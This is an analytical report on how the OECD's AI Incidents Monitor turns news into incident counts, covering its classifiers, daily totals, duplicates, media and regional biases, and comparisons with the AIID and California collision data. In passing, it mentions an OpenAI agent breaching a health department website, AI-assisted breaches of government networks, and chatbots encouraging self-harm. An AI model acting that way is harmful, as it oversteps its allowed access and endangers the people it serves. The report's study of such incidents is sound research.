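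The list captured on 12 November includes examples of later coverage. One record concerns Christopher Woolcott, who was convicted in Britain of using ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. AIM dates the record 10 November 2026, when the news was about his conviction and sentence rather than the fraud itself.

Another record with the same date covers Australia's plan to create an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. In its rationale, AIM accepts that the regulator is secondary information, but it labels the record an incident because the breach had already happened. AIM has therefore either counted the breach twice, if it already had a record of it, or added it to the database five months late.

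A longer window would catch some follow-ups, but not coverage of a trial a year later. AIM would need to identify such late stories as follow-ups and attach them to the original record. The Complementary Information label suggests that the classifier can sometimes identify follow-ups.

### How many records AIM adds

The OECD gives two figures for AIM's daily output on the same page. In a summary table, about 1,000 AI events a day lead to "around 10" incidents or hazards. Just below the table, the average is 30 a day. The totals in AIM's lists allow a rough check:

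| Capture in 2026 | Newest record | Total | Average daily increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | 19 June | about 15,951 | |
| 12 November | 10 November | about 18,935 | 21 |
| 28 November | 27 November | about 19,438 | 30 |

Each increase is measured from one newest-record date to the next. The increases suggest that 30 a day is roughly right for November and that 10 is out of date. If the two figures instead counted different things, such as 30 labelled events that merge into 10 records, the total should grow by only about 10 a day. The lists also suggest more than 10 a day. The June list has 13 records dated 19 June, and the list captured on 28 November has at least 12 dated 26 November, the date at which its top 20 records end.

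The total can also change without new events, because the OECD is using its current method to reprocess the incidents and hazards it collected before November 2024. If the new models reject some old records or merge duplicates, the total falls, and the table understates how many new records AIM is adding. If the models split old records, or the OECD adds old events that the earlier detector missed, the table overstates that number. The rise from 21 to 30 a day is therefore weak evidence that incidents became more frequent during 2026.

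The reprocessing should make old and new records easier to compare, but it probably can't fix every difference. The OECD says it covers incidents and hazards already collected, which would leave out anything the old detector missed. In December 2026 the work was still under way, with no published completion date. Until it finishes, comparing records from before and after November 2024 may mean mixing o3-mini's labels with those of a tagger that got the type of harm wrong 43% of the time.

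### Whether the documentation is current

On 2 December 2026, the method page still named GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which OpenAI released between May 2024 and January 2025. Whether OpenAI still offered all three on that date is unconfirmed, but if it had withdrawn any, the OECD must have switched models without updating the page. A switch would matter to anyone studying trends, because a new model given the same instructions can differ in what it classifies as an incident, a hazard or other news.

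The two Korean summaries suggest that a model from that period was still writing records in November 2026, because a model with more recent training data would be less likely to mistake 2026 for 2023.

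## What the monitor's counts can and cannot show

The OECD's AIM listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026. The total has grown quickly, but the count alone can't show whether the growth comes from AI doing more harm, the press taking more interest, or the way AIM turns news into records.

### From harms to records

Interpreting AIM's counts requires distinguishing the harms that occur, the harms the press reports, the reported harms AIM detects, and the records AIM publishes. Suppose faulty models in public agencies, including the welfare agency, cause 1,000 harms a year for two years.

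| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harms the press reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reported harms AIM detects | 60 | 150 |
| Records AIM publishes | 66 | 225 |

In the second year, journalists are more interested in algorithms and report twice as many of the harms. They also use the term "AI" more often, so more stories carry a tag that AIM looks for, and the share it detects rises from 60% to 75%. More cases reach the courts too, and the late coverage creates extra records, so AIM publishes 1.5 records per detected harm instead of 1.1. The number of records more than triples while the number of harms stays the same:

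$$1000\times0.10\times0.60\times1.1=66,\qquad 1000\times0.20\times0.75\times1.5=225$$

AIM's real total also includes many records that describe no harm. When Mengesha and colleagues checked it in 2026, AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so 37% of its records were hazards. Six of the first 17 records in the OECD's list captured on 2 December are hazards, a similar proportion. Four of those six are financial warnings, from Denmark's central bank, a British banking regulator, the rating agency Fitch and a former OpenAI researcher. Warnings like these raise AIM's total even if they help to prevent harm.

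The same list appears to include one harm twice. One record describes an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks, and another combines what looks like the same breach with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain.

A single record can also cover any number of harms. The welfare agency's treatment of several hundred families would be one record, as is a fake photograph of one actress. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm that one model does to many people.

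Mengesha and colleagues examined a real case in which the quantities differ. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
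| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

On these estimates, the share of such conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%, although the number of harmful responses grew. Someone who looked only at the AIM records would conclude the problem had become almost ten times worse.

The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every major chatbot. They also used OpenAI's tests of its models in "challenging" conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation was rising. The remaining 32% of their simulations were inconclusive.

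### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD puts the growth in context by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI events in the news. This helps because if Event Registry adds thousands of news sources, it will probably find more incidents and more of the other AI news too, so the ratio may hardly change.

On AIM's front page, in captures from June, September and December 2026, the OECD states that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". But in a January 2026 talk at AAAI, an AI conference, the system's developers reported that the number of incidents was rising while the rate "remains stable". Both could be true if they cover different periods, or if one includes hazards and the other doesn't. The front page doesn't give a period for the fall. Comparing shares from before and after November 2024 is also risky, because the change of classifier that month could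 have moved the share in either direction.

Even a clear fall in the share of AI events that are incidents wouldn't show that AI had become safer. Suppose AIM finds 30 incidents among 1,000 AI events a day, a share of 3%. A year later, investment and product launches have doubled the number of AI events to 2,000 a day, and AIM finds 45 incidents. The share has fallen to 2.25%, although incidents have risen by half. A safety rate would have to divide incidents by a measure of use, such as conversations held or miles driven. The volume of AI news is a poor substitute because it can rise when share prices move, while a scoring system that an agency has quietly used for years gets little coverage.

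The OECD's February 2026 paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, also looks at shares of coverage. It sorts AIM's data into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and identifies three patterns in their shares: increasing, intermittent and declining.

Shares of coverage add up to 100%, so a surge in one theme can lower another theme's share even when the number of reported harms in that other theme is growing. If privacy accounts for 100 of 500 records one year and 150 of 1,000 the next, its share falls from 20% to 15% while the number of privacy records rises by half. The OECD accordingly describes some risks as gaining visibility relative to others.

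### Harms that the press misses

The press doesn't overlook the same proportion of harms everywhere, which makes comparisons of shares less reliable. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the report must then be collected and judged to be within the database's scope. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

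Sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims have the best chance of appearing in the monitor's counts. Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm that has little chance, in which a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

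Coverage is uneven across regions. African countries accounted for about 1.3% of AIM's incidents and 4.2% of the AIID's between February 2020 and July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Iradukunda considers the gap structural, because both databases depend on public reports and few organisations in Africa monitor AI harms. As a result, harms that are diffuse or happen inside institutions stay hidden. Most of the recorded African incidents involve deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easier to spot. The two Egyptian records in AIM's list of 2 December are examples, one about a fake photograph of an actress and the other about a singer's cloned voice.

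The structural explanation accounts for the low percentages of African incidents in both databases, but not for the threefold difference between them. The AIID scans African news sources and fact-checking services, which probably explains part of the difference. AIM may still have more African incidents in total. Applying the percentages to Mengesha and colleagues' totals for the two databases suggests roughly 120 in AIM and 60 in the AIID.

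Many countries seem to have no records. On 27 September 2026, the country menu in the OECD's search form included 23 of Africa's 54 countries, and Tanzania and Tunisia were among those missing. The menu probably lists only countries with at least one record, since it also left out Iceland, an OECD member.

Coverage of work is also patchy. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) collected 600 AIM incidents tagged as affecting workers, with 6,744 news reports, and found 57 labour incidents in the AIID. These totals aren't comparable. The AIM search covered only the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 and relied on the old tagger, which marked 35% of the 600 as future threats. Ledford chose the 57 by hand from all 721 incidents in the AIID and left out harms that hadn't happened yet.

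Ledford concluded that neither database reveals labour harms well enough to guide policy. AIM had a filter for workers, but it grouped people whom AI might replace with engineers under pressure to build it. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford had to search by keyword. A search for "scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant, while 23 of the 44 incidents returned for "hiring" were irrelevant.

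Ledford also suspected that AIM overrepresents entertainment, because stories such as the Hollywood strikes attract a lot of coverage. A warehouse that uses software to set exhausting shifts may harm more people without being reported in the news.

AIM's September 2026 search form has more options related to labour, including trade unions as an affected group and human resource management as a business function, but few recent records have the business function filled in.

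### Software or editors

AIM's main advantages are speed and scale. It usually processes a story within four days. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases, it had about ten times as many entries as the AIID, which had 1,460. AIM also applies the same definitions and models to every story it receives, while the AIID's coverage depends more on what a fairly small group of people notice and care about. Of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. But AIM's single set of rules doesn't guarantee consistent labels, as the record on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini shows.

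The AIID's human editors can check whether a submission describes a distinct incident and attach a report to an incident that happened years ago, neither of which AIM can currently do. Contributors can submit court filings, academic articles and social media posts as well as news. Most send in what they come across, but some use keyword alerts and translation software to look for missed cases.

The self-harm counts suggest that this work is useful. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in AIM, although AIM is much larger. But these numbers are tiny, and the AIID's six may include people who had suicidal thoughts but didn't act on them, whom the AIM figure excludes.

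Careful editing still can't make up for incidents the press doesn't report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AIID's self-driving incidents with the collisions that companies testing such cars must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the department recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to 0.20 at most.

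The mismatch is partly because the AIID's set includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas supervised by a human, while the official reports include collisions too minor for newspapers to cover. But the AIID's monthly counts would still have been almost useless for judging whether self-driving collisions were increasing. The test didn't involve AIM, which relies on the news even more heavily.

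Abraham and colleagues propose treating incident counts as a noisy signal, as public-health agencies treat reported cases of a disease. Analysts would first correct the counts for reporting delays, how widely people use the technology, and bursts of media attention. A panel of experts would then decide which of six phases a type of harm had reached. The phases run from no evidence of the harm, through rare occurrence, rapid expansion, and persistence with or without effective controls, to a harm that is rare because controls work.

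The proposal needs experts because the statistics failed without them. When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases by a fixed rule, the phases from the AIID and the California data matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. They did better by reading the AIID's reports with some knowledge of the industry, which let them identify Waymo's early tests, the arrival of its rival Cruise and Cruise's withdrawal as turning points. But they made these judgements themselves and already had the California data, so it isn't clear that an independent panel would do as well.

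AIM could serve as an early signal in such a system. A sudden cluster of similar records would give experts a reason to look for better data, such as accident filings, surveys or figures from the companies involved.

### How researchers and the OECD describe the data

AIM's records come from news articles selected by software, but some researchers have treated it as more than a news monitor. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), a study from Fordham University, calls AIM "internationally curated" and lists academic publications, government reports and civil-society organisations among the monitor's sources. The study analyses 3,494 AIM records collected in October 2024, before the current classifier came into use.

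Despite this mistake, the study's descriptive findings still hold as findings about news coverage. The number of records per month rose from 12.0 before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 95.9 afterwards. The study reports this as a 4.6-fold increase, but its own figures give an eightfold one.

The study recommends rules for particular sectors because the incidents in AIM cluster in a few themes, including self-driving cars and facial recognition. Because AIM finds incidents in the news, these clusters could equally reflect where AI does most harm or what journalists like to cover. They might be better evidence of harm if experts had assembled the records from many kinds of sources.

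The clusters may reflect AIM's entry filter, since "self-driving car" and "facial recognition" are two of the OECD's five example tags. The study analyzed each record's concept tags along with its title and summary, so it was always likely to find these two themes. Its recommendations, such as simulation tests for self-driving cars, may still be sensible, but AIM's totals are weak support for them.

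The OECD acknowledges that AIM's records cover only a subset of incidents and that it doesn't verify the articles, and it warns of "various errors and omissions". It also asks people not to report AIM's information as the official view of the organisation or its members.

The OECD's description of AIM has also become more accurate. On 21 June 2026, the OECD described it on the *AIM* front page as an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources". By 27 September, the OECD had changed this to an "automated media discourse monitor". The new wording is a better fit because AIM's only source is the news and its hazards include many warnings and forecasts. The OECD still promises insight into "the risks and harms of AI systems" on the same page. That is reasonable for individual cases but much less so for the totals.

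Adding the planned submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions would help. Submissions will follow the common reporting framework, but on 2 December 2026 the OECD gave no launch date. A ruling in favour of one of the welfare families could give AIM a case that no newspaper had covered and whose facts a judge had examined.

Regulators may offer less information at first. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports.

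Each new source will also raise AIM's total, even if the amount of harm stays the same. To keep the figures comparable over time, the OECD would need to label every record with its source type so that users could count the news-based records separately.
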